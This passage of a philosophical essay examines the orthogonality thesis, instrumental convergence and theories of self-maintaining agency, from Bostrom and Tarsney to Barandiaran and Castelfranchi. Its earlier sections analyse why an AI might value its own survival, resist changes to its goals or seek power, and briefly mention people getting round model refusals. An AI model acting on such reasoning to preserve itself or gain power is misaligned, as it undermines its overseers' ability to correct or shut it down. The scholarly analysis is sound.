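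They then try using the same sense in both premises. If the sense is general intelligence, the premise about goals becomes doubtful, because humans do revise their goals on ethical grounds and act accordingly, and a superintelligence should be able to do whatever we can. If it is instrumental intelligence, the premise about control is in trouble. Programs already play chess and Go better than any person, but such a program knows nothing about the world outside the board, so how would it come to threaten anyone? (Narrowness was an easier objection to make in 2021 than it is now that language models answer questions on almost any subject.)

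Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He describes a paperclip maker that wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It compares the two goals by its current standard, which is how many paperclips each would lead to. Usually, continuing to want paperclips would lead to more of them. Bostrom expects agents to protect their final goals for the same reason, since a future self that wants something else will do less for what the agent wants now.

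The same calculation can sometimes favor changing goals. In another of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI threatens to smash the paperclip maker and every paperclip it comes across unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return, the more powerful AI offers to make and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker calculates that accepting will lead to more paperclips, so it changes its goal.

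The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a machine couldn't simply see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must always have been to make paperclips until something worthier came along, as judged by some deeper standard, and not to maximize them. This answer is consistent. But if dropping a goal for a worthier one shows that it was never the agent's final goal, then it is true by definition that agents don't drop their final goals for worthier ones, and we can't use that claim to predict what an actual machine will do when it reflects.

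Müller and Cannon also ask why a Go-playing superintelligence would work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off, but never conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Häggström answers that it could consider this claim about promises and reject it as false. To an agent that values only winning at Go, keeping a promise is better only if it helps the agent win. He accepts that this makes "better" relative to the agent's goal. He also accepts that a moral realist, who thinks some things are good whatever anyone wants, would object, and he leaves that issue partly open.

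Häggström has the stronger position in this exchange, although he hasn't shown that all intelligence is instrumental. A confidence trickster has to know why people keep promises and what makes them ashamed, and he uses that knowledge to rob them. The argument about extinction requires a machine that understands people at least that well, but the machine needn't care about what it understands. Müller and Cannon could reply that anyone who completely understood moral reasons would be moved by them, but Hume denied exactly this. Even if they were right, a machine might, as Bostrom points out, be excellent at means-ends reasoning and still lack whatever faculty a complete understanding requires.

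Humans revise their goals when they reflect on them, but this shows only that some intelligent beings do so. To refute the orthogonality thesis, you would have to show that every sufficiently intelligent being would.

### Values that came with evolution

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, raises an objection that rests on biology rather than moral insight. He argues that intelligence and values can't be separated as the thesis assumes, because they evolved together in living things. An animal that spits out a bitter berry, for example, avoids the risk of being poisoned by it. Following the psychologist Donald Campbell, Heylighen calls such mechanisms vicarious selectors, because they stand in for natural selection by eliminating a bad action before it kills the animal. Perception is selective in a similar way, since eyes pick out dangers and opportunities and largely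 ignore the rest of the scene.

On its own, this is a claim about how minds on Earth came about, so a defender of the thesis can accept it. Bostrom expects evolved creatures to care about food, injury and offspring, but says an artificial mind needn't care about any of them. Likewise, birds' wings evolved to benefit birds, but people can build wings for cargo planes.

But Heylighen also has an argument that would apply to possible minds as well as evolved ones. It starts from the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of an action's endless consequences are relevant. A chess game with about 30 possible moves per turn and 60 turns has about 30⁶⁰ possible sequences, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, which is more than the number of particles in the universe, and the real world is far less tidy than chess. Heylighen concludes that no computer could search through all the possibilities, and that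 a system with a single goal and no other values for judging what matters would be overwhelmed by them. He allows that a misguided company might build an AI obsessed with paperclips, but thinks it "astronomically unlikely" that such an AI would gain the power to exterminate humanity.

The chess example can also be used against this conclusion. Chess programs beat us without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences. They need ways of telling which positions are promising, and you could call these values, but they serve the goal of winning. If the aim were to lose all your pieces, a program could learn that giving up a queen is promising. So the frame problem may show that a capable agent needs a great many lesser values suited to its goal, but it doesn't show that the goal has to be sensible or the lesser values human.

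If a system's sense of what is relevant has developed around one goal, it may be badly suited to another, so giving the system a new goal may take more than changing one line. A machine that had learned to look after ecosystems wouldn't become a brilliant paperclip maker as soon as somebody edited its reward function. It would still pick out the features that matter for ecosystems, and somebody would have to retrain it. That makes arbitrary goals harder to install, which affects how likely such agents are much more than whether they are possible.

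Heylighen's remaining argument is that language models learn human values along with human knowledge, because they are trained to continue human writing. If you ask one to design a system that maximizes paperclip production, it won't suggest using people as raw material, because nothing in its training text makes that a plausible continuation. Heylighen puts the probability of that suggestion at zero and infers that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models.

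If this is right, it is a good reason to expect certain machines to have fairly human values, and it counts against Bostrom's guess that inhuman goals would be easier to build. But it describes what one method of training tends to produce, so it can't show that no other method would produce something different. It also sits awkwardly with other things Heylighen says. Users may ask these systems for help with bombs or blackmail, so developers have to train them to refuse, and people still find ways round the refusals. If knowledge and values really came as a package, this wouldn't be necessary. (What experiments on trained models have found is a separate matter.)

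### Staying alive as a means

Almost any goal may give an intelligent system a reason to survive, even though nothing discussed so far shows that survival limits which goals it can have. In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom argues that some instrumental goals are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These include gathering resources, improving one's own thinking and staying in existence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the last of these with the example of fetching coffee, which an agent can't do if it's dead.

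Let p be the probability that an agent's goal comes about if the agent survives, and q the probability if it doesn't. Measured by the goal's chance of success, survival is worth p − q to the agent. For a delivery robot halfway along its route with nobody to replace it, p might be 0.95 and q is 0, so it has a strong reason to avoid a truck. If a second robot is waiting to take over, q might be 0.9, and survival is worth only 0.05. If the robot's goal is to rid a nature reserve of machines and it is the last machine left, p is 0 and q is 1, so it has a reason to destroy itself.

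Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks how far this reasoning holds when we know nothing about an agent's final goals. He imagines an agent that maximizes expected utility, with utilities drawn at random. The draw favours no outcome in advance and allows any pattern of preferences, except that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all the outcomes. He measures power by the range of lotteries (assignments of probabilities to outcomes) the agent can bring about.

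Suppose there are three outcomes, A, B and C. If the agent is destroyed, each has a probability of 1/3. If it survives, it can raise the probability of any one of them to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others, or it can do nothing and leave everything at 1/3. Let it value A at 1, B at 0.5 and C at 0. Its expected utility is then 0.5 if it is destroyed and

½ × 1 + ¼ × 0.5 + ¼ × 0 = 0.625

if it survives and favours A. With other values it might favour B or C instead, but unless it is indifferent between all three, it does better by surviving. Tarsney proves that this holds in general whenever one option extends the available lotteries in every direction. If surviving only let the agent raise the probability of A, an agent that disliked A would gain nothing from it. A random agent would then be more likely than not to choose survival, but not certain to.

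Tarsney acknowledges that the application to survival relies on an idealized assumption that a surviving agent could always get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. The last machine in the nature reserve can't do this, because its presence is a problem even if it does nothing.

His results are also of limited use for predicting real choices, since most of these open some possibilities and close others. Suppose one option lets an agent rule out any one of three outcomes, leaving the other two with probability 1/2 each. Another option lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent content with any outcome except one prefers the first option, which gives it an acceptable outcome for certain instead of with probability 4/5. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes prefers the second, which gives it a 3/5 chance instead of 1/2.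 Neither option is more powerful for agents in general, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power could predict what a random agent will probably choose. The exception is an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain. Such power is attractive whatever the agent wants, unless it already expects to get what it wants or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice.

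The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow had objected in 2024 that such results can be trivial. As Tarsney reports it, Gallow accepts that there are some convergent instrumental goals but doesn't count power among them. If you define power as the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without sacrificing anything, then power is useful by definition and the claim is uninteresting. Tarsney answers that his definitions don't refer to the agent's own ends, and that his theorems, though elementary, imply something about behaviour: an agent may give something up or take a risk to gain more power. The objection matters less for survival, because being alive isn't defined as being able to get what you want. It remains uncertain how often real situations are close enough to the idealized ones.

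Heylighen rejects instrumental convergence altogether, partly because an agent that tried to remove every obstacle to its goal would never finish listing them, from hurricanes to nesting birds. This argument applies to an agent that insists on removing every obstacle, but not to one that only responds to particular threats, such as a robot that steps out of the way of a truck.

### Which way the link runs

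Having a goal is therefore connected to trying to survive, and this holds for a wide range of goals, including pointless ones. This connection might seem to satisfy strong definitions of agency, since even a sand-counting machine would have a stake in its own existence.

But the connection runs in the wrong direction for strong definitions, which require an agent's goals to come from its interests or its continued existence, so that some goals couldn't be its own. Instrumental convergence starts with any goal and derives a reason to survive from it. Since the reasoning applies to counting sand as well as to finding food, it doesn't show which of these goals is the agent's own. And, as with the robot bound for the harbour, the agent loses that reason once its survival no longer serves the goal.

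Bostrom suggests that keeping its goals would often matter more to an artificial agent than its own survival. Software can be copied, so a program might not resist deletion if an exact copy would go on pursuing the same goal. By contrast, a hungry animal that can't find its usual food will look for something else to eat, changing what it pursues in order to survive.

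## The view that an agent's goals come from keeping itself in existence

Several philosophers and biologists argue from survival to goals, the reverse of Bostrom's argument. They hold that a living thing must keep doing certain things to stay in existence, and that this gives it goals nobody chose for it.

The philosopher Hans Jonas put the idea in terms of metabolism, the chemistry by which an organism turns food into its own body and into the energy to run it. A stone can go on existing without doing anything, but an organism has to keep replacing its materials as they break down. Its organization lasts through these replacements, but only as long as they continue. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) quotes Jonas's 1968 remark about metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal". In his view, an artefact such as a clock counts as one thing because people remember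 what it is for, whereas an organism's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject".

Stuart Kauffman argued in *Investigations* (2000) that a physical system can act "on its own behalf" only if it can reproduce itself and carry out at least one work cycle. A work cycle is a process that uses energy to do something and then returns to its starting point. A car engine performs work cycles but doesn't meet Kauffman's definition, because it can't make another engine.

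Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke applied this line of thought to robots in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009). They distinguished behavioural autonomy, the ability to interact with the surroundings in a stable and flexible way, from constitutive autonomy, the ability to produce and maintain oneself as a distinct thing. A robot vacuum cleaner that finds its own way round a flat has only behavioural autonomy. They argued that its goals therefore have meaning for its designers and owners but not for the robot. They also required a system to adjust its behaviour to stay within the limits it can survive, since a system might produce itself and still do nothing about an approaching danger.

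### Three conditions

Barandiaran and colleagues developed this view in the most detail. They expect few people to dispute that an agent is a system doing something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. Starting from this description, they ask what would make each part of it true independently of any observer.

The individuality condition requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. An observer can group a table, a lamp and a computer together as a "workplace", but nothing about these objects separates them from the rest of the office. A cell makes its own membrane, so its boundary doesn't depend on an observer.

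They support this condition with a regress argument. Suppose an observer has to say where an agent ends and its environment begins. The observer is an agent too, so something has to settle where the observer ends. If that takes another observer, the same question arises about that one, and so on without end unless some agents draw their own boundaries.

This argument is about boundaries, but it also works for goals. On goals, Barandiaran and colleagues say only that an observer's standards are insufficient. If a thermostat gets its goal from the householder, the householder's goals must also come from somewhere, and they can't all come from yet another person. Both versions of the argument show that some agents must have boundaries or goals that didn't come from someone else. Neither shows that every agent must, so the thermostat could still be an agent with a goal it got from the householder.

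The condition they call interactional asymmetry requires the agent to be an active source of what happens between it and its environment. This is hard to define. One proposal, which they find in Kauffman's work among others, is that an agent supplies the energy for its actions. This doesn't fit a gliding bird, which supplies very little energy because the wind carries it, even though gliding to a perch is still something the bird does. Another proposal is to look for statistical evidence that changes in the agent come before changes in the environment. This may not distinguish a man who dives off a cliff from one who falls, since they move in almost the same way except for a split second at the top.

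Barandiaran and colleagues look instead at who changes the conditions of the interaction:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent and E is the state of the environment. The left sides of the first two equations are the rates at which S and E change. The functions F and G give those rates from both states, so the agent and the environment affect each other. Q is the set of conditions that govern how they do so, such as whether the man's feet are on rock. These two equations are symmetrical, and you can't tell from them which state belongs to the agent.

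The last equation breaks the symmetry. Here p is the part of Q that the agent can alter, Δp is a change in p, and H gives that change as a function of the agent's state during a limited period T. The diver's leg muscles contract and his feet leave the rock, and from then on gravity determines nearly all of his motion. The fall is his action because his own state changed the conditions, even though it is as passive as the other man's. The outcome also depends on the parts of Q that he can't alter, since the same muscle movements in the middle of a field would have produced a small hop.

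Barandiaran and colleagues admit that this is incomplete. A modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition of the interaction or as a state that changes during it. The distinction then depends on an observer's choices, which is what they were trying to avoid.

The normativity condition requires a goal or norm that the system can fail to meet and that comes from the system itself. A robot can fail to deliver a pizza, but only by the standard of whoever wanted the pizza.

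### Five cases

Barandiaran and colleagues test the conditions on five cases:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the active source? | Does it generate the norm? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the result benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
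| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose metabolism guides it along a chemical gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gas has no boundary of its own, because the container holds it in place. The cell makes its own membrane, but in passive osmosis it does nothing to drive what crosses it. The person with the tremor is an individual and his body powers the movements, but they aren't directed at anything. The kitten must stay within a certain temperature range to live, so being warmed meets a norm that its own body sets, but its mother does the warming. Only the bacterium meets all three conditions, since it makes itself, powers its own swimming and regulates that swimming in a way that keeps its metabolism going.

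The verdicts are sensible, but the column about norms applies two different tests. The osmosis and the warming pass because their results are good for the cell and the kitten, while the tremor fails because the movements don't respond to any norm. Suppose the patient is lying in the snow and his tremor happens to keep him warm. If a good result is enough, the tremor is now an action. If the movement has to respond to the norm, the tremor still isn't an action, but passive osmosis shouldn't have passed either. This inconsistency doesn't change the verdicts on the cell and the kitten, which fail on asymmetry anyway, but it leaves open whether an agent's behaviour has to be sensitive to its own needs or only has to serve them.

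### The definition

In the definition that Barandiaran and colleagues arrive at, an agent is an autonomous organization that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment, by norms that its own conditions for survival establish. Spelled out, a system S is an agent for a particular coupling C with an environment E if and only if:

- S is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and would tend to run down if it were cut off from the network.
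- E consists of the processes outside S that can affect S and that S affects.
- S depends on certain conditions, which its own organization specifies and which depend in turn on E.
- S alters the constraints on C, and these alterations help to maintain some of the processes that make up S.

In a bacterium, for example, enzymes build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting apart. The sugar outside feeds both, but it isn't part of the bacterium because the bacterium didn't make it.

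The definition doesn't mention chemistry, and Barandiaran and colleagues allow that the processes could be habits or patterns of brain activity. This leaves room for acquired norms that have little to do with staying alive. They think that a living thing is an agent if living requires active regulation, but that an agent doesn't have to be alive.

They also conclude that nobody should treat a system as a model of an agent if it only optimizes a function fixed from outside. That rules out the robot in the corridor, whichever end its reward is at, along with AIXI and every other reward maximizer of that kind.

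### From ending to failing

This definition works only if a self-maintaining system has norms of its own. The argument that it does starts from precariousness, which means that the system's processes will run down unless the system keeps renewing them. Whether a cell survives therefore depends partly on what it does. On this argument, the cell has to act in ways that keep it going, and if it doesn't, it fails by a standard that comes from its own organization.

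Most of this is ordinary biology, but the last step is doubtful because "has to" here means "has to, in order to continue existing". A sandcastle has to stay dry in order to continue existing, but it hasn't failed at anything when the tide destroys it.

On this view, a sandcastle has no goals because it does nothing to preserve itself. A candle flame is a harder case, because its heat melts the wax, which climbs the wick and burns, producing more heat. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue that a flame doesn't produce or repair the constraints that sustain it, such as its wick, whereas a cell makes its own membrane. This difference in how flames and cells keep going is real, but it doesn't explain why stopping should be bad for the cell and not for the flame.

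Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, frame the problem using Hume's argument that you can't derive what a thing ought to do from statements about what it is. Drawing on Kant, they reply that norms can come from the conditions that make a thing possible. They compare this to the rule against lying. If everybody lied all the time, nobody could communicate in language, so truthfulness is one of the conditions for communicating. Similarly, feeding is one of the conditions for a bacterium to exist.

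But the rule against lying only applies to people who want communication to continue. A bacterium presumably has no wishes about whether it continues to exist, so the argument still lacks an explanation of why continuing to exist should be the standard.

The best explanation is that a cell isn't a thing that also happens to maintain itself. Maintaining itself is how it exists, and if that stops, no cell remains for any other standard to apply to. This is a good reason for choosing survival if the cell has any standard at all. It also means that the standard depends on the cell's present organization and not on its history, unlike Basl's teleo interests. If a lightning strike assembled a working cell by chance, natural selection would have given it no ends, but it could still starve. (Whether the standard also depends on how an observer frames the system is a separate dispute.)

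It doesn't follow that dying is bad for the cell. The argument supports normativity, meaning that the cell's activity can succeed or fail, much better than it supports a welfare interest. Someone who thinks only conscious beings have a welfare could accept everything so far and still deny that anything is good or bad for a bacterium.

In a 2024 review of three essays on agency in nature, Moss asks whether this tradition has got any further than Kant. Kant thought we can't avoid judging organisms to be purposive, but he treated this as a fact about human judgement, which could guide research without explaining where the purposes came from. Moss wonders whether terms such as "autonomy" now explain this or are only placeholders for an explanation.

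### A cell with two ingredients

Barandiaran and Egbert built a mathematical model to show what it could mean for a system to generate its own norms. They reduce the cell's whole metabolism to a single chemical, A, which turns food, F, into more of itself and also decays into waste:

2A + F ⇌ 3A

A → waste

Let a be the concentration of A and f the concentration of food. Then

da/dt = (k₁/2) f a² − (k₂/6) a³ − k₃ a

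The three terms are growth from food, the reverse of that reaction, and decay. Barandiaran and Egbert set the constants k₁, k₂ and k₃ at 1, 0.45 and 1.

Suppose the food stays at 1.4. If a is 2, growth adds 2.8 and the other two terms remove 2.6, so the metabolism grows. If a is 1.5, growth adds about 1.58 and the other terms remove about 1.75, so it shrinks. The threshold is about 1.76. If a starts above it, a settles at about 7.57, and if a starts below it, a falls to zero.

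With less food, the cell needs a larger metabolism to survive, and eventually no metabolism is large enough. If we set the rate of change to zero and divide by a, we get

0.075a² − 0.5fa + 1 = 0

This has a solution only if (0.5f)² is at least 0.3, so f has to be at least about 1.095.

These results divide the cell's possible states into regions. In the viable region, the cell will stay alive if its food supply doesn't change. In the precarious region, it is alive but will die unless its food increases. For instance, the cell whose metabolism had shrunk to 1.5 would recover if its food could jump at once from 1.4 to 1.6. In the terminal region, the cell is alive but nothing can save it, because food can't get through its membrane fast enough.

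For each precarious state, Barandiaran and Egbert also work out the smallest steady increase in food that would bring the cell back to the viable region in time. They call the set of these increases the normative field. When food is low, a cell with a small metabolism needs a steep increase, while one with a large metabolism has longer to recover and needs only a gentle one. Failure can therefore come in degrees, which earlier models didn't allow because they had only a boundary between living and dying.

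This is what Barandiaran and Egbert mean by establishing a norm. The norm consists of facts about what would happen to the cell under different conditions, so they call it "virtual" and say that it has no causal effect. Nobody wrote an instruction to find more food into the equation, and nothing inside the cell represents one.

Whether the cell follows the norm is a separate question, and to study it they let the cell swim. It runs and tumbles as *E. coli* does, and a small random error sometimes makes it misjudge whether the food is increasing. The cell follows the norm when its swimming changes its food supply in the direction that the normative field requires.

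They show three typical runs, which start at different distances from the richest food. One cell first swims the wrong way, turns round too late and dies. Another starts in the precarious region and strays twice on its way to the food, but survives. The third also survives. When they replace these haphazard swimmers with a cell that always heads straight for the food, it survives from more starting points than a cell that stays put. From some states it still dies, even though it does exactly what the norm requires, because it can't swim fast enough.

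The model shows that a researcher can work out from a system's own dynamics what would rescue it, without first choosing a goal for it, but not that the system is better off for being rescued. Zero and 7.57 are both stable states of the equation, and calling the first dead and the second alive is an interpretation added to the chemistry.

The problem of the useful tremor arises again in this model. The cell's swimming responds only to the food outside, not to the state of its metabolism. This works because more food always helps in the model, but Barandiaran and Egbert accept that a system like this can follow its norms "blindly". They don't offer it as a complete agent, and they suggest connecting the swimming to the metabolism so that a starving cell could behave differently from a well-fed one. Without that connection, a cell might swim towards a chemical it can't use, as some real bacteria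 do. In the model's terms, that movement neither follows the norm nor violates it, though for a starving cell the result would be the same as a violation.

### Information that matters to survival

Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert took a more general approach in *Semantic Information, Autonomous Agency and Non-equilibrium Statistical Physics* (2018). A system's state can carry a great deal of information about its surroundings, and they wanted to know how much of it matters to the system's continued existence. Their method is to scramble the information and see what happens. They break the correlation between the system and its environment at the start, leave everything else as it was, and compare the outcomes at a later time τ:

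ΔV = V(p_τ) − V(p̂_τ)

Here p_τ gives the probability of each state the system could be in at time τ, and p̂_τ gives the same probabilities after scrambling. V measures viability, which they define as negative entropy:

V(p) = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is higher when the probabilities are spread over more states. On this view, a living thing keeps itself within a narrow range of states, while a dead one can decay into a great many.

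For example, suppose that food is equally likely to be in any of the four corners of a pool, and that a small animal remembers which corner the food is in. That memory holds two bits of information. Suppose also that the food spreads out enough for the animal to survive if it goes to the correct half of the pool. With its memory intact, the animal is certain to end up in its one living state, so V is 0. If we scramble the memory, the animal has a 1/2 chance of living and a 1/16 chance of ending up in each of eight dead states. V is then −2.5, so ΔV is 2.5 bits.

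Kolchinsky and Wolpert then look for the least information that would keep viability as high as it was. Here that is the one bit that specifies which half of the pool to go to, since the other bit doesn't affect viability. They call this amount semantic information because it is the part that means something for the system's survival.

If we scramble a thermostat's information about the room, the house may freeze, but the thermostat will normally last just as long, so by this measure the information has no value for the thermostat's existence. A delivery robot's information about an approaching truck would have value, but the customer's address would not, unless the owner scraps robots that miss their deliveries.

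However, the measure depends on a good definition of viability. A frozen bacterium also keeps to a narrow range of states, perhaps narrower than a swimming bacterium's. Low entropy therefore isn't the same as being alive, and somebody still has to decide what counts as the system continuing to exist.

### Goals without agency

López-Díaz and Gershenson agree that self-maintaining organization can give a system goals, but they deny that this makes it an agent. They separate four conditions that other writers often run together:

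- Autonomy is the ability to regenerate the constraints on which the system depends, while matter and energy flow through it.
- Goal-directedness is a bias towards states that keep the system viable.
- Agency is the ability to adjust its dealings with the environment in light of possible futures, using an anticipatory structure that it produces itself.
- Open-endedness is the ability to change the range of possibilities that matter to it.

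They place Barandiaran and colleagues among those who equate agency with robust goal-directedness, and call that approach too permissive because flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all return to stable states. This is unfair to the 2009 definition, which requires a network of processes that sustain one another and so excludes thermostats.

López-Díaz and Gershenson make a stronger point about anticipation. An animal that shivers when it gets cold is correcting a problem that already exists, while one that stores food in autumn is acting on a shortage that hasn't happened yet. They reserve "agency" for behavior closer to the second animal's, provided that the organism produces and maintains whatever makes it look ahead.

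They suggest a way to test for this. Researchers would first predict a system's future viability from its present surroundings and its reactions to them. They would then add the internal variables that supposedly look ahead, and see how far the prediction error falls:

G_pred = L₀ − L₁

L₀ is the error without these variables and L₁ is the error with them. Next, the researchers would disrupt the same variables, while controlling for general damage, and measure how much worse the system became at choosing actions that keep it viable. Both effects are necessary because an internal state might predict the future without influencing behaviour, or influence behaviour through ordinary feedback. López-Díaz and Gershenson describe the whole programme as preliminary.

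It isn't obvious whether a swimming bacterium anticipates anything. It responds to a change in concentration that has just happened, which sounds like ordinary feedback, but as a result it often reaches food before its metabolism fails. If it doesn't anticipate anything, López-Díaz and Gershenson could still say that it has a goal of its own, which is to remain a viable unity, and deny only that it is an agent. Their disagreement with Barandiaran and colleagues is therefore mostly about what else an agent needs, and much less about where its goals come from.

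### What the view excludes

On this view, the thermostat cannot have any goal of its own, whether 20 degrees or 30 degrees, because nothing it does keeps it in existence. If it lets the house freeze, it may still be in perfect working order.

The delivery robot has no goals of its own either, whether it is heading for the customer's door or the harbour. People who object only to the robot driving off the pier may not want a result this strong. Even recharging isn't the robot's own goal. A bacterium that runs out of energy can no longer maintain its membrane and falls apart, but a robot with a flat battery can sit on the pavement until somebody plugs it in. The result would be different for a robot that wore out continually and had to make its own replacement parts. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that even a synthetic, nonliving system could be an agent if it had the right organization. Driving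 into the sea could still hardly be such a robot's own goal, because it would end the activity that its goals came from.

The bacterium has goals of its own, such as reaching sugar it can use and getting away from poison. If an engineer altered it to swim towards the poison, an observer could correctly ascribe that goal to it, but on this view the goal would not be the bacterium's own.

Survival is a much weaker basis for assigning goals to a bacterium that isn't in danger. In Barandiaran and Egbert's model, the normative field is zero throughout the viable region, so a well-fed cell that swims in circles is neither succeeding nor failing. They point out that a region that looks safe at one level of description may be precarious at a more detailed one, and real cells do have to keep repairing themselves even when food is plentiful. But this need for repair doesn't determine where a well-fed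 cell should swim.

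## Views that make a goal the agent's own without reference to survival

The need to survive determines very little about what a well-fed animal should do next, and even less about what a person should do. Someone choosing between the violin and the cello will live just as long either way, yet one of them may be what she really wants. Several writers have therefore looked for other ways to tell when a goal belongs to the agent pursuing it. Most ask where the goal came from or what the agent can do with it.

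### An agenda of its own

Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition to separate agents from ordinary computer programs. In their view, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, affects what it will sense later, and does all this "in pursuit of its own agenda". Biehl cites them in support of the stronger view, which that phrase does seem to express.

But they allow an agenda to consist of either evolved drives or goals "designed in by some other agent". They accept that a thermostat counts as an agent, at the very bottom of the scale, and that a bacterium does too. On their view, a warm room doesn't have to benefit the thermostat.

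Their definition excludes some programs for reasons unrelated to their agendas. A payroll program fails because its output doesn't normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and doesn't run again until somebody calls it. A spell checker that a writer starts by hand usually fails for the same reasons, but one that monitors her typing and corrects mistakes as she goes might pass. Both checkers aim at correct spelling, which was the writer's aim first.

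The word "own" still excludes some systems. Franklin and Graesser say that nobody else has to feed an agent its input or interpret its output, so an agenda is apparently the system's own if the system acts on it without an operator. A remote-controlled car has no agenda of its own, because a person decides every turn. A delivery robot has one as soon as the operator types in the address and walks away, even if the address is in the harbour and going there would destroy the robot.

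That is slightly more than a weak definition requires, but it doesn't rule out any goal, so Biehl's example belongs on the weak side of his own distinction. Franklin and Graesser hint at something stronger when they say that all their agents are goal-oriented, by which they mean that the agents don't simply act in response to the environment. But a thermostat seems to do just that, so either the explanation is too strict or the thermostat shouldn't have counted as an agent. They concede that their class of agents is too large to be useful without further conditions.

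### Goals that come from motivations

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, add a condition about where goals come from. They sort everything into a hierarchy and define each level in Z, a mathematical language for specifying software. Without the notation, the definitions come to this:

- An object has a set of actions it can perform and a set of attributes, which are features that somebody could perceive.
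- An agent is an object with at least one goal, where a goal is a state of affairs to achieve in the environment.
- An autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation, which is a desire or preference that can lead it to generate or adopt goals.

An object can very easily be an agent in this sense. A coffee cup on a table is only an object, but once you fill it with coffee, it serves your purpose, and Luck and d'Inverno count it as your agent for storing coffee. In a café, a waiter who sees a half-full cup of lemon tea has to decide whether it is still storing somebody's tea or is just an object he can clear away. Luck and d'Inverno claim only that the cup satisfies a goal, not that it has one. Their definition is even more permissive than Russell and Norvig's, since a cup perceives nothing.

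The cup got its goal from a person, as the thermostat did from its householder. Goals can't all come from somebody else, so Luck and d'Inverno conclude that some agents must generate their own. They trace these goals to motivations, which don't derive from anything further. Greed is a motivation because it doesn't specify a state of affairs, whereas robbing a bank is a goal that greed may lead to.

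Their main example is a robot in a car factory with motivations that they call achievement (fixing tyres to cars), hunger (keeping up its power level) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). The robot normally generates goals of attaching tyres, but it may switch to recharging when its power is low or decide to pause when it is about to overheat. They call it autonomous because nobody imposes these goals on it.

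Luck and d'Inverno's *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models* (1995) explains how such an agent chooses. The agent has a store of goals it knows about. A function m gives a number to each set of goals in the store, according to how well achieving them would satisfy the agent's motivations. The agent then takes on the set gs with the highest value of

m(motivations, current goals, gs)

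Suppose the factory robot has a full battery, and attaching the next tyre scores 5 while recharging scores 1. The robot attaches the tyre. A few hours later, the low battery has raised the score for recharging to 8, so the robot goes to the charger.

This gives the robot real flexibility, because nobody has to tell it when to stop for power. But m does the same job as a reward function, and the robot's designers chose it, which is why a robot in a car factory is so strongly motivated by tyres. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, makes a similar objection to a model by Witkowski and Stathis. The agents in that model set their own agenda of goals, but they do so using a preference ordering they did not choose, so the goals they set are only subordinate ones.

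Motivations are also hard to distinguish from goals. The robot's "hunger" is a drive to keep its power level up, which is a state of affairs much like keeping a room at 20 degrees, so it already looks like a goal. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe suggest in *Autonomy* that we regard an agent's motivations as innate. But a robot's innate motivations can only come from its engineers, whereas an animal's come from evolution.

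By this test, the delivery robot is an agent but not an autonomous one. If its engineers gave it a motivation to be near deep water, it could generate its own goal of reaching the harbour.

### Adopting somebody else's goal

People often adopt others' goals without losing their autonomy, and the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi tried to explain how. His *Guarantees for autonomy in cognitive agent architecture* (1995) separates executive autonomy from motivational autonomy. An assistant who may book any flight that gets her employer to Rome has executive autonomy about the trip. To have motivational autonomy, she needs goals of her own. Castelfranchi argues that "self-interested goal adoption" protects those goals, which means that an autonomous agent takes on another's goal only if doing so serves a goal it already has.

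In *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, Castelfranchi (2011) defines adoption more exactly. Agent x adopts y's goal p if x comes to have p as a goal because x believes that y has it. The adopted goal lasts only as long as that belief, so a courier who learns that the customer has cancelled no longer has the goal of delivering the parcel. The motive for adopting a goal can be selfish. Castelfranchi quotes Adam Smith's remark that we get our dinner from the butcher's and baker's regard for their own interest, not from their benevolence.

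The rule describes trade reasonably well, but it is a lenient test of whether a goal is the agent's own. A conscript who would rather hold a bridge than face a firing squad adopts the goal of holding it because that serves a goal he already had. Under the rule he is still autonomous, even though he doesn't care about the bridge, because he controls which orders he accepts. That control may be worth very little when the alternative is death.

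Adoption also depends on the agent's beliefs. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a blog post that summarizes a book by Rosaria Conte and Castelfranchi, points out that agents can have false beliefs about their interests, and that one agent can influence another to adopt a goal that isn't in the second agent's interest. For example, a saver who is deceived into handing his money to a fraudster is still following the rule for adopting goals.

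The more serious difficulty is that the rule can't explain why an agent has its first goal. Suppose an agent adopted goal C because it served B, and B because it served A. If A was the agent's first goal, there was no earlier goal for it to serve. *A General Theory of Intelligence* explicitly describes such a starting point in NARS, a reasoning program. NARS works out its derivative goals itself, but it derives them from original goals, which come from outside as input.

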